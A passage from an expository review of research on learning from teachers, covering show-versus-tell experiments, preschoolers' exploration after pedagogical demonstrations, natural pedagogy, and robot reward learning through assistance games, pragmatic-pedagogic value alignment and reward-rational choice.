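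Exaggeration also has a limit that the legibility formula does not include. In a scene with two goals, Dragan and Srinivasa could raise the score indefinitely by bending the path further, because the formula compares only those two goals. A person who sees a hand swing far out to the side may instead conclude that the robot is broken or has a different goal. They therefore limited how inefficient the path could be. *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) reports user studies in which exaggeration within such a limit made the goal clearer, while motion beyond it confused people and made them less confident.

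### Showing compared with telling

A teacher can also put the lesson into words, and *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compares this with showing. In the study, 164 pairs of people played a game in which the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles gained points, triangles were worth nothing and squares lost points, and colour helped to indicate how many. The learner saw shapes and colours but not points. All the teachers saw the points, and some also saw the shapes and colours. After each round, the teacher either sent messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. The table gives the learners' average scores after ten rounds.

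| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher averaged 59, the same as those who received messages from teachers who could not see the shapes and colours, so those messages were of almost no use. These teachers could only describe where an object was or what the learner had just picked up, which helped little when the next round had a different layout. Demonstrations worked about equally well whatever the teacher could see.

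Words conveyed detail better than demonstrations did. When a teacher collects a pink circle, a learner can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the combination matters. Learners who watched demonstrations came to favour circles in general. Only those whose teachers could write about shapes and colours gave enough weight to the combination that was worth most.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) followed this up with rules of varying difficulty. The objects now came in two colours, two shapes and two fills, and each was worth plus or minus one point. In the easiest rules, a single feature determined the value. A harder rule might make solid pink and hollow blue objects good and the rest bad. Among 208 pairs, people learned the rules better from messages than from demonstrations, and the gap widened as the rules became more complex. People who had watched demonstrations tended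 to settle on a simpler rule than the true one.

In a second experiment with 284 pairs, hiding the features from the teachers again seriously harmed teaching by message but not by demonstration. With the harder rule, teachers who used demonstrations found the game easy, while their learners found it hard. Sumers and colleagues conclude that learners have to work out the rule from a demonstration, whereas a teacher using words can state it directly.

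Most of these demonstrators did the task rather than showing it in Ho and colleagues' sense. In the 2020 game their own points did not count, so they could have picked up a bad object on purpose or collected only one kind to make a contrast, but they mostly played for the highest score. The teachers in the second 2023 experiment did the same, and 75% of their demonstrations earned the maximum. Eight seconds left little time for detours, and teachers who saw only points could not tell which features to contrast. The studies therefore compare words mainly with competent performance, and demonstrators who chose their examples more deliberately might narrow the gap.

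The learners could not ask questions either, and the lessons were all rules about visible features. Sumers and colleagues note that people still rely heavily on demonstration in music, dance, sport and cooking, even where specialised vocabulary is plentiful. They suggest combining the two methods, using a demonstration to convey the general idea and words to correct the details.

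## What children conclude from what a teacher shows and leaves out

People who watch a demonstration can also learn from what it leaves out. Suppose an adult who knows a toy well pulls a tube on it to show a child that it squeaks, and then stops. If the toy also lit up and played music, the adult would probably have shown that too, so the child has reason to think it only squeaks. If the adult had pulled the tube by accident, the child would have heard the same squeak but learned nothing about what else the toy does.

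In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues derived this inference from the teacher and learner equations and tested it on preschoolers.

### Why an omission is evidence

Suppose a toy has four parts, one of which is a squeaker, and at least one part does something. There are fifteen possible combinations of parts that work and parts that do nothing, and a child might consider them all equally likely. The squeaker works in eight of these combinations and is the only working part in one of those eight. If an adult makes the toy squeak by accident, the child should therefore give "it only squeaks" a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. This is weak sampling, because the adult did not choose the squeaker for what it does.

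A teacher who knows the toy can show any or all of the working parts. The more she shows, the fewer hypotheses a literal learner has left, so she will usually show several if she can. At α = 1, she behaves as follows:

| Number of parts that work | Combinations that include the squeaker | Chance that she shows only the squeaker |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 3 | 1/4 |
| Three | 3 | 1/13 |
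| Four | 1 | 1/40 |

A pragmatic child who sees only the squeaker should now be about 50% sure that the toy does nothing else. A second round of reasoning raises this to 65%, and further rounds take it towards certainty.

Bonawitz and colleagues consider a toy with many parts and a teacher who can show parts that work or parts that do nothing. They argue that she will prefer to show working parts. These are rarer, so seeing one raises the learner's belief in the right hypothesis more than seeing one that does nothing.

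The inference depends on the teacher having finished. If someone calls her away after the squeak, the child can't tell whether she would have gone on to show the light and the music. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that the missing demonstrations are then no evidence that the other parts don't work. In the four-part example, the squeak would still be slight evidence that the toy only squeaks if she was equally likely to start with any working part, because the squeaker is more likely to come first when few other parts work. The child's belief that the toy only squeaks would rise to 27%, well short of 50%.

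### Four introductions to one toy

The researchers built a toy out of coloured pipes and gave it four functions that were hard to spot. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a hidden button lit up the end of a blue tube, a pad played notes, and two black tubes contained mirrors. Eighty-five children between four and six years old played with it at a science museum, after one of four introductions:

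- **Teaching.** The experimenter said she would show the child how her toy worked, pulled the tube, said "This is how my toy works!" and pulled it again.
- **Interrupted teaching.** She said and did the same, then announced that she had forgotten to write something down and had to go and do it.
- **Accident.** She said she had just found the toy, pulled the tube as if by mistake, sounded surprised and did it again.
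- **No demonstration.** She drew the child's attention to the toy but did not make it squeak.

She then told every child to see if they could figure out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

| Introduction | Playing time | Share of time on the squeaker | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 119 s | 68% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Interrupted teaching | 180 s | 53% | 5.3 | 1.3 |
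| Accident | 133 s | 38% | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | – | 6.2 | 1.2 |

The taught children stopped playing sooner, kept mostly to the squeaker and found fewer of the other functions. Each difference between the taught group and the other groups combined was significant.

The interrupted lesson is crucial to the argument because it differs from the complete lesson only in whether the teacher had the chance to show more. In both lessons, she knows the toy, addresses the child and uses the same words and actions. By contrast, an adult who sets off a squeak by accident speaks differently from a teacher, seems not to know the toy and makes no claim about how it works, and any of these differences might encourage a child to explore.

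The comparison between the taught and interrupted groups is less secure than the overall result, because Bonawitz and colleagues did not report a separate test of it. On two measures, the interrupted group fell between the taught group and the group that saw the accident. In the first minute of play, taught children tried 3.2 kinds of action, compared with 3.8 after an interrupted lesson and 4.9 after an accident. This pattern would arise if the interruption weakened the children's inference from omission without removing it, or if any friendly lesson also narrows what children try for some other reason.

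### Someone else's lesson

If children consider why a teacher chose her examples, they should be able to learn from a lesson meant for someone else. The teacher fits her examples to what her pupil already believes, and may leave out things the pupil already knows or would find dull. An onlooker can therefore draw the same conclusions as the pupil only if the two have similar beliefs.

In a second experiment with 64 preschoolers, the experimenter either taught the child directly or went to a table about two metres away while the child watched. At the table, she gave the same lesson to another child or to the watching child's parent, or she said to herself that she liked to make her toy squeak and squeaked it twice.

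| What the child saw | Share of time on the squeaker | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson for the child | 52% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| A lesson for another child | 60% | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| A lesson for the parent | 37% | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| An adult pleasing herself | 36% | 5.1 | 1.0 |

Children who watched another child being taught played much as if they had been taught themselves, while those who watched their parent being taught explored about as widely as those who saw an adult amuse herself. Total playing time did not differ reliably this time. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent, but note that they learned to make the toy squeak equally well in both cases. The researchers also do not know how the children thought adults differed from them, since a child might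 think that adults know more about toys or less.

The taught children's conclusion was reasonable but false, because the experimenter deliberately withheld three functions. Had she shown all four, the children would have learned them all and had little left to find. The researchers therefore think that whether teaching is worth the exploration it discourages depends on how much the teacher knows and how likely the learner is to find things alone. One simple remedy they suggest is to let children investigate first and teach them afterwards.

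### Finding out that a teacher left something out

A child who later discovers functions that a teacher left out also learns something about the teacher. *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) describes a 2014 study by Gweon, Pelton, Konopka and Schulz. Six- and seven-year-olds explored a toy and then watched a puppet teach a beginner about it. The puppet always demonstrated one function. Some children knew that the toy had only that function, and others knew that it had three more. The second group rated the puppet lower, although both groups saw the same accurate demonstration. When the puppet later demonstrated one function of a new toy, children who had seen it leave out functions explored that toy more widely.

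Gweon and Asaba studied when this ability develops. Each child watched videos of two puppets teaching Elmo, the *Sesame Street* character. One puppet showed its toy's only function, and the other showed one of its toy's four functions. The children rated how good a job each puppet did, from 0 to 20. The study included 28 six- and seven-year-olds and 64 younger children.

| Age | Which puppet came first | Rating of the complete lesson | Rating of the incomplete lesson |
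|---|---|---|---|
| Six and seven | Complete | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| Six and seven | Incomplete | 15.9 | 8.6 |
| Five | Complete | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| Five | Incomplete | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Four | Complete | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| Four | Incomplete | 16.8 | 15.0 |

The older children rated the incomplete lesson lower whichever lesson they saw first. The four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had already seen a complete one. Gweon and Asaba excluded 34 other children of these ages because they did not rate a puppet that called a ball a "cup" lower than one that named things correctly. Including them did not change the pattern.

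To test whether young children just give high marks to whoever comes first, the researchers asked 12 more children to rate the puppet that named things wrongly before any other, and they gave it only 9.6. Another 18 children (bringing the total in these experiments to 82 four- and five-year-olds) first rated a puppet that named things correctly, but this practice did not help them mark down the incomplete lesson afterwards. In a final experiment, 32 four-year-olds saw both lessons before choosing the better teacher, and 72% chose the one who gave the complete lesson. The order of the lessons made no difference.

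Gweon and Asaba suggest that younger children have trouble thinking of what the teacher could have done instead (the "choice set" in the models) until someone shows them a better option. Children have a similar difficulty with language. Those under six often accept that a boy ate "some" of the cookies when he ate them all, even though three-year-olds who hear about a friend with glasses will choose the face with glasses and no hat.

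This complicates the explanation of the squeaking toy. Preschoolers behaved as if they thought the teacher would have shown them anything else the toy did, yet children of the same age do not readily notice when a teacher has left out something she should have shown. Making an inference may well be easier than criticising someone who has caused a wrong one, as the research on language suggests. But younger children may also explore less after a lesson for some simpler reason.

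Preschoolers can make finer judgements when they have a standard to compare with. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon (2017) first showed children a teacher who knew and taught all four functions of a toy, and told them she was a good teacher. The children then watched videos of four other teachers and rated them on the same 20-point scale. In each video, the teacher was exploring the toy when a learner walked in and asked how it worked, so children could see how many functions she had found by then.

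| What the teacher had found | What she taught | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| One dull function | That function | 11.5 |
| All four functions | One dull function | 7.8 |
| All four functions | Two dull functions | 11.9 |
| All four functions | Two interesting functions | 12.1 |

The first two teachers gave the same lesson, but the children were more lenient towards the one who had shown all she knew. They also rated teachers more highly for teaching two functions rather than one. How interesting the functions were made no difference, although other children had rated the two songs well above the beep and the buzz. The study was small, with 24 of the 34 children tested included in the analysis. Seven of the ten excluded had simply placed each new teacher lower than the last. Allowing for a teacher's ignorance is part of judging whom to trust, a process researchers have modelled more fully.

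### Natural pedagogy

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely offer a different explanation, the theory of natural pedagogy. It holds that human communication is specialised for passing on cultural knowledge that a learner could not work out alone, such as what a tool is for. Adults use ostensive cues to signal that they are about to teach. These include eye contact, pointing, calling a child by name and the sing-song speech people use with babies. Infants treat what follows these cues as important and generally true, without needing to reason about why the adult chose it.

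Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, cite evidence that fits the theory. When an adult turns on a lamp with her head, children are more likely to copy this odd method if she addresses them with such cues. If they merely see her do it, they tend to use their own method. According to Butler and Tomasello (2016), by age four, children who see an adult demonstrate that one unfamiliar object is magnetic conclude that all objects of that kind are.

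In the theory's best-known experiment, an adult hides a toy in one place, A, several times, and the infant finds it there each time. She then hides it in a second place, B, in full view. Many infants of around ten months still search at A. Psychologists had usually attributed this mistake to poor memory or an inability to stop repeating a rewarded action. In 2008, József Topál and colleagues found that ten-month-olds made the mistake 81% of the time when the adult used the usual communicative cues, but 41% of the time when she hid the toy without them. They proposed that the cues lead infants to treat the game as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

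In a published reply, John Spencer, Evelina Dineva and Linda Smith gave a simpler explanation. They reproduced the results without any assumption about teaching, by simulating infants who remember the hiding place less well when an adult's social cues are present. Joanna Szufnarowska and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2014, in *Is ostension any more than attention?* According to natural pedagogy, eye contact prepares infants to follow an adult's gaze to whatever she is about to teach. Szufnarowska and colleagues found that six-month-olds also followed her gaze if she had shivered beforehand without looking at them. Shivering attracts attention without communicating anything, so eye contact may work just by getting an infant's attention.

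The toy experiments address a different part of the theory. The interrupted teacher gave all the usual cues and children still explored, so Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that the cues are not enough to make children draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. Children who watched another child's lesson received no cues themselves and explored less, so cues directed at the learner are not necessary either. This fits the approach that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls inferential social learning, in which people learn from others by reasoning about their minds.

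The two accounts are compatible, however. Eye contact and the use of a child's name are good signs that someone is teaching, and a learner who reasons about teachers would notice them. The watching children also saw the experimenter direct her cues at the other child. Bonawitz and colleagues add that natural pedagogy is a theory about infants, and that preschoolers may have learned from experience that lessons can come without cues.

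### Attention, rules and surprise

A child might keep to the squeaker without concluding anything about the other parts. The lesson may draw attention to the squeaker and away from everything else, or the child may hear "This is how my toy works!" as a rule about how to play and feel some pressure to obey it. The wording of a demonstration can have this effect. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* cites work by Clegg and Legare in which children copied pointless actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after hearing "this is how she always does it".

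Obedience to a rule could still explain how children explored after watching someone else's lesson, because they might suppose that a rule for another child applies to them and that a rule for a grown-up does not. The interrupted lesson is a better test because the experimenter drew just as much attention to the squeaker and said the same sentence about how the toy works. If attention or obedience were the whole explanation, children in the interrupted lesson should have explored as little as the ones whose teacher finished.

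The 2014 puppet study's results are also hard to explain by attention, because the lessons were identical and only the children's knowledge of the toy differed. Many of the older children whom Gweon and Asaba asked about their ratings said that the puppet had shown one thing when there were four, so they were treating the lesson as information about the toy. Children's wider exploration of a new toy also suggests this, though they might also feel less bound by the rules of a teacher who has let them down.

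Some children saw no demonstration and so had nothing to be surprised by, yet they explored as widely as those who saw the accident. This is evidence against the explanation that teaching has no effect and that the surprise of an accident or a sudden departure encourages exploration.

It is still unclear what two-year-olds infer when a teacher shows them one way to play with a toy. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, note that a toddler could conclude that the toy has only one function, that the way shown is the most enjoyable, or that it is the only way allowed. All three conclusions follow from the assumption that a teacher shows everything that matters, and they differ only in what the learner thinks the lesson is about.

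### Younger children and other cultures

To find out whether children learn to make the inference at school, Shneidman and colleagues repeated the first toy experiment with 77 American two-year-olds. Their felt toy beeped, buzzed and had a mirror and an embroidered duck under its flaps. Taught children spent 66% of their playing time on the beeper, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an accident. The difference between the taught and interrupted groups was also significant when tested directly. Taught children tried fewer kinds of action than any other group, including one that saw no demonstration, but they spent no less time playing overall.

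A second experiment compared 30 children from an American city with 36 from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico. Adults in these villages seldom teach young children directly and expect them to learn by watching. The children were two or three years old, and almost none had been to preschool. The experimenter either told the child what a toy did and made it beep, or pressed its beeper absent-mindedly while talking on the phone.

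Both the Mayan and the American children spent more of their time on the beeper after a lesson than after the phone call. The Mayan children tried an average of 4.2 kinds of action after a lesson and 5.4 after the phone call, and the American children tried 2.9 and 5.5. The gap looks smaller among the Mayan children, but the difference between the cultures was not significant. All the children saw a demonstration, so the experiment alone can't show whether the lesson reduced exploration or the phone call increased it.

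Age mattered only among the Mayan children. After a lesson, the older half spent 85% of their time on the beeper and the younger half 49%. Earlier research had found that adults talk to Mayan children directly more often as they grow, so being spoken to directly may strengthen the inference even if school is unnecessary. Shneidman and colleagues call this preliminary because the taught group included only 17 Mayan children. They also cite an earlier finding that is hard to reconcile with natural pedagogy. Cues such as eye contact affected how much American infants copied an adult, but made no difference to Yucatec Mayan infants.

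Hunter-gatherers rarely teach children past their early years. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* suggests that this may be partly because teaching narrows what children explore, while a mobile life rewards flexibility.

### Later replications

Zsoldos and Király's study of 148 Hungarian preschoolers is a partial replication. Their new toy also had four functions. One group saw the experimenter demonstrate one function and heard her say "This is how this toy can be played with!" A second group saw her break off a demonstration. In two more groups, the children explored the toy until they found a function themselves. The experimenter then briefly took the toy away and said either "Super!" alone or "Super!" followed by the sentence about how to play with it. A fifth group just played with the toy.

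| Who found the first function, and what the adult said | Share of time on that function | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, "This is how…" | 52% | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Adult, then broke off | 29% | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Child, "This is how…" | 53% | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Child, "Super!" only | 43% | 6.1 | 1.0 |

Children who received a normal lesson again tried fewer kinds of action than the other three groups in the table. The difference in functions found was in the expected direction, but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for two comparisons. The difference between the lesson and free play was significant. Playing time did not differ. The broken-off demonstration was also a weaker control than the original one, because the experimenter's excuse replaced her sentence about how to play.

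Children who found the function themselves and then heard that sentence spent as much time on it as those who saw the adult's demonstration. They did not explore significantly less than the children who just played. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can work together. The result also makes sense if children attend to how the example was chosen. The adult approved a function that the child had happened to find, which gives the child little reason to conclude that the toy has no others. Similarly, Xu and Tenenbaum found that learners extended new words more widely when they had picked the examples themselves.

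The evidence for this contrast is not clear-cut. The researchers also analysed all four groups by who found the first function and what the adult said. Children who heard the sentence about how to play found fewer other functions if the adult had demonstrated the first one, but not if they had found it themselves. However, children who heard the sentence used fewer kinds of action overall, and this difference did not reliably depend on who had found the first function. The researchers also replaced ten children who were unwilling or unable to find a function, so the groups that explored first may have contained keener explorers.

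Zsoldos and Király also mention a study by Yu and colleagues in which a knowledgeable teacher asked an open question about a toy instead of demonstrating it. The question conveyed what mattered without limiting how children explored.

The most recent test, Sebree's undergraduate thesis at the University of Oregon, found less than earlier ones. *Flexible Minds in Context* (2026) analysed the play of 217 children, most of them between three and six. In a video, an adult with a push-button light said either "This is how my toy works" or "I wonder how this toy works". The children then saw pictures of her turning the light on, either by pressing the button or by waving a finger above it.

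Children spent the same share of their time on the action the adult had shown, whether or not she had claimed to know the toy. If she had turned it on by waving, children who heard that claim tried fewer other actions than those who didn't. When she turned it on in the expected way, by pressing the button, the two groups explored equally little.

Sebree had expected a weaker effect because the toy was so simple. It did only one thing, and children could do little with it besides press and wave. Whatever the adult had said, they averaged less than one other kind of action, so there was little exploration for her words to reduce.

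## Pragmatic inference in learning rewards from people

While the children in the toy experiments had to work out what a toy does, a household robot has to work out what its owner wants, and it often has to start helping before it is sure. She is worse off if it guesses wrong, so she has a reason to make her wishes clear, and the robot has a reason to expect her to.

### One reward that only the human knows

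Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this situation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward at every step, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and learns from the human's actions. Later papers often call this an assistance game.

A robot that used ordinary IRL to copy the goals of people it watched in the morning might learn the goal of getting coffee for itself. In the game, its goal is for the human to have coffee. Ordinary IRL also assumes that the human acts as if no robot were there, but someone making coffee efficiently won't show a robot where she keeps the spare supplies. The game gives no separate bonus for teaching or learning, so the players do both only because it raises the reward they share.

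In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes either two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then works alone and makes either 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Someone acting in isolation would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5. Its best guess is the average, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

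More generally, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, while someone acting in isolation would do so only at exactly 0.5. One such game is enough to prove that acting optimally in isolation is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects the person to act that way. It doesn't show that the difference is usually large. In this game, better teaching raises the average total over all values of θ from 69 to about 69.3.

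Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they simulated a human steering a robot around a grid, after which the robot had to act alone from a random position. A human acting in isolation steered straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A human who was teaching also visited other rewarding areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations. It used ordinary IRL in both conditions, so the teaching condition paired a pedagogic teacher with a literal learner.

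The benefit depended on how rational the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expects random movements learns nothing from them. If it expects perfect movements, many reward functions predict the same route, so the human can't show which is right. Teaching worked best between these extremes.

The researchers also proved that the players can find their best joint strategy by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem in which some facts are hidden. The robot needs to keep track only of its current belief about the human's reward, not of everything she has done. But this solution assumes that the players can agree on a strategy before the game starts, which the researchers concede is unrealistic with real people.

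### A human who anticipates the robot's conclusions

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced that agreement with the kind of reasoning in Shafto and colleagues' teaching equations. Their solution combines three equations:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) × b(θ)

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)]

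Here, s is the state of the world, b is the robot's belief, θ is what the human wants, and a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions. A prime marks the value at the next step, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

The first equation is a softmax, like the rule for someone doing a task. A higher β means the human chooses the best action more reliably. But Q is now the team's expected total reward, which depends on what the robot will believe and do after seeing her action. In the second equation, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the softmax probability of her action as the likelihood. The third adds the current step's reward to the value of what follows. The robot picks the action with the highest expected Q, given its uncertainty about θ.

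These equations are circular, like Shafto and colleagues'. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task. At each step, called a backup, they already know the value of later situations and look for an equilibrium, meaning a rule for her choices and a rule for the robot's updates that fit each other.

Shafto's teacher wants the learner to believe the right hypothesis, whereas this human wants a good result and teaches the robot only as much as will help her get it.

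### Soup or salad

In Fisac and colleagues' example, a robot helps a human make either soup or salad. Both need toasted bread and chopped tomatoes. The soup also needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do, and the salad needs chopped spinach. The human wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot then works out that she wants soup, but a robot using ordinary IRL does not.

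A simplified version shows why. Suppose the salad lacks only spinach, the soup lacks only puréed tomatoes, and the robot is 80% sure she wants salad. She can add spinach or wait, and if she waits, the robot will add spinach or purée the tomatoes. The right dish is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and β is 5.

A literal robot assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. Under that assumption, a human who wants salad could either add the spinach herself or leave it to the robot, so she would wait half the time, while one who wants soup would wait 99% of the time. When the human waits, the robot's belief in soup rises only from 20% to 33%. It still considers salad more likely, so it adds the spinach and ruins the soup.

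Now suppose the robot will purée the tomatoes if she waits. Someone who wants salad would lose her meal by waiting, so she waits less than 1% of the time. If she waits, the robot is now 97% sure that she wants soup, which justifies its decision to purée.

There is also a worse equilibrium. If the robot always adds spinach when the person waits, someone who wants soup can't get it whatever she does, and someone who wants salad will get it either way. Neither has a reason to prefer one action, so the robot learns nothing from her waiting and has no reason to change. The team then makes the right dish 80% of the time, compared with 99% in the better equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people tend to settle on the most obvious convention.

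They then simulated a kitchen with four recipes, to which the robot initially assigned equal probability. The table shows how often the team made the right recipe.

| Simulated human | Ordinary IRL | Pragmatic robot and pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always chooses the best action | 71% | 100% |

The two columns differ in the human's behaviour as well as the robot's, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The simulated human also behaved exactly as the robot expected, which real people may not do.

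### When a literal robot cannot be corrected

In the simplified kitchen, a literal robot could be at most one-third sure that the goal was soup, whichever action the human chose. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that this kind of limit arises whenever the best action for one goal is also a best action for another.

Their example is a human and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks already stand in a tower, and each player will add one more. An L needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other shape needs both blocks at the side. If b is the literal robot's prior for the second shape, its belief after seeing the human put a block at the side can rise to at most

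2b / (1 + b)

This is because a block at the side is the only good first move for the second shape but one of two good moves for the L. If b is below one-third, the result stays below one-half. The robot then builds an L whatever the human does, putting the next block on top if she puts hers at the side, and at the side if she puts hers on top.

One round of reasoning removes this limit. The human imagines a literal robot that usually makes the choice it thinks best but sometimes makes the other. This robot is slightly more likely to build the second shape if she starts at the side, so a perfectly rational human will start there if she wants that shape and on top if she wants an L. A pragmatic robot that expects this can identify either goal from her first move.

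If the imagined robot never made mistakes, it would build an L whichever move she made, and she would have no reason to prefer either, as in the worse kitchen equilibrium. When its mistakes are rare, one move is only very slightly better than the other, and only an extremely rational human would consistently choose it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round is enough for the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. The blocks meet these conditions, but the office supplies do not, because the human loses a little by signalling and her three actions cannot distinguish every value of θ.

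The researchers tested their method by calculation, without human participants. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more to what they do. But a person who wants an L and doesn't think about the robot may well start at the side, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape.

### Other signals as choices

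People reveal what they want in many ways besides demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each signal as a choice from a set of options:

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

Here c is the option the person chose and r is her reward function. The grounding ψ maps each option to robot behaviour, and r gives the reward for that behaviour. When ψ maps an option to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

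| Signal | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two motions | That motion |
| Demonstration | Any motion | That motion |
| Push on the robot's arm | Any push | The planned motion, bent to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Switching it off or leaving it on | Stopping there or carrying on |
| Instruction | Any instruction | A random motion that fits the words |
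| Praise or criticism | Either one | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |
| State of a room | Any state | What people may have done to leave it that way |

Suppose the household robot is about to cross a rug and doesn't know whether its owner minds. Crossing is worth 2 to her if she doesn't mind and −2 if she does, while stopping is worth 0. With β at 1, she would switch the robot off 88% of the time if she minded and 12% of the time if she didn't. If the robot initially thought both possibilities were equally likely, it should become 88% sure that she minds when she switches it off. It can infer this only if it considers that she could have left it on.

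The same formula lets a robot combine signals by multiplying their likelihoods, and choose which kind to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for settling details. A person's choice of signal may also be informative, because someone who hits the off switch could have given the robot a gentle push instead.

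A goal image fits this scheme, where the options are the other photographs the owner could have taken. Suppose that in the kitchen with sixteen possible scenes, an acceptable scene is worth 1 and any other 0. The robot starts with a 10% belief that both colour and place matter, then sees the red cup on the tray. At β = 0, its belief stays at 10%, as under weak sampling. At β = 2, it rises to 17%, and as β grows, it approaches the 31% that strong sampling gives.

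The formula scores each photograph by the scene it shows, not by what the robot will conclude from it, so it does not by itself model the owner as a pedagogic teacher. To account for teaching, the robot has to assume that she scores each photograph by how well the robot will serve her after seeing it, as in Fisac and colleagues' model.

As with demonstrations, that matters only if the robot will have to do more than copy what it sees. If the red cup is in the dishwasher, for example, the robot needs to know whether a blue cup will do. An owner who expects this and has a blue cup has a reason to photograph the blue one instead, so the robot can learn from the fact that she didn't.

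### Instructions and descriptions

Jeon and colleagues point out that, for instructions, their scheme is equivalent to the RSA model. A robot that hears "do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But if its owner had wanted that, she would have told it not to move, so she probably wants it to go around the water.

An instruction says what to do now, while a description of what someone likes can also help with later choices. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare the two using a guide who advises tourists picking mushrooms. The guide can tell a tourist which mushroom to take, or say how good a feature is, such as "spots are worth +1". An utterance's usefulness is

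U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

H is the number of choices the tourist will make after hearing the advice. U_present is the expected reward from the mushrooms in view, and U_future is the average expected reward from patches the guide cannot see. Suppose an instruction is worth 2 now and 0.2 later, while a description is worth 1.4 now and 0.9 later. The instruction is better for a single choice, by 2 to 1.4. Over four choices the description is better, with an average of about 1.03 per choice compared with 0.65 for the instruction.

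A pragmatic listener can therefore use the kind of advice to infer how far ahead the guide was thinking. An instruction suggests that she was thinking only of the patch in view, so the listener should be cautious about generalising from it, whereas a description suggests that she was thinking further ahead. The listener can infer the horizon H and the reward function together instead of assuming a value for H.

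Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people, each of whom advised 28 simulated tourists. Most participants used both kinds of advice, favouring instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. The researchers then gave all 2,772 pieces of advice to several artificial listeners and measured how well each would choose in new patches.

A literal listener earned an average of 0.79 points per choice, and a pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. A listener that knew the true horizon earned 0.93, slightly less than the one that inferred it, which suggests that people did not follow the model exactly. People also preferred true descriptions to exaggerated ones, even when the model predicted that exaggeration would lead to better choices.

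Many requests both instruct and describe. If a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight happens to be expensive, her choice alone might suggest that she likes expensive flights. Her words suggest that the airline matters more. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model such a speaker as a mixture:

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

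Here u is the request, θ is the customer's preferences, and M is the set of available flights. The first term covers words chosen to get the right flight now, and the second covers words that describe her preferences in general. The researchers set α to one-half.

The researchers paired online workers to play a flight-booking game. One player received made-up preferences over eight features and had to convey them to the other. They then tested their model on 91 games in which the players had communicated especially well. Given the requests, the model had to choose the best flight in each of 1,000 new sets of three.

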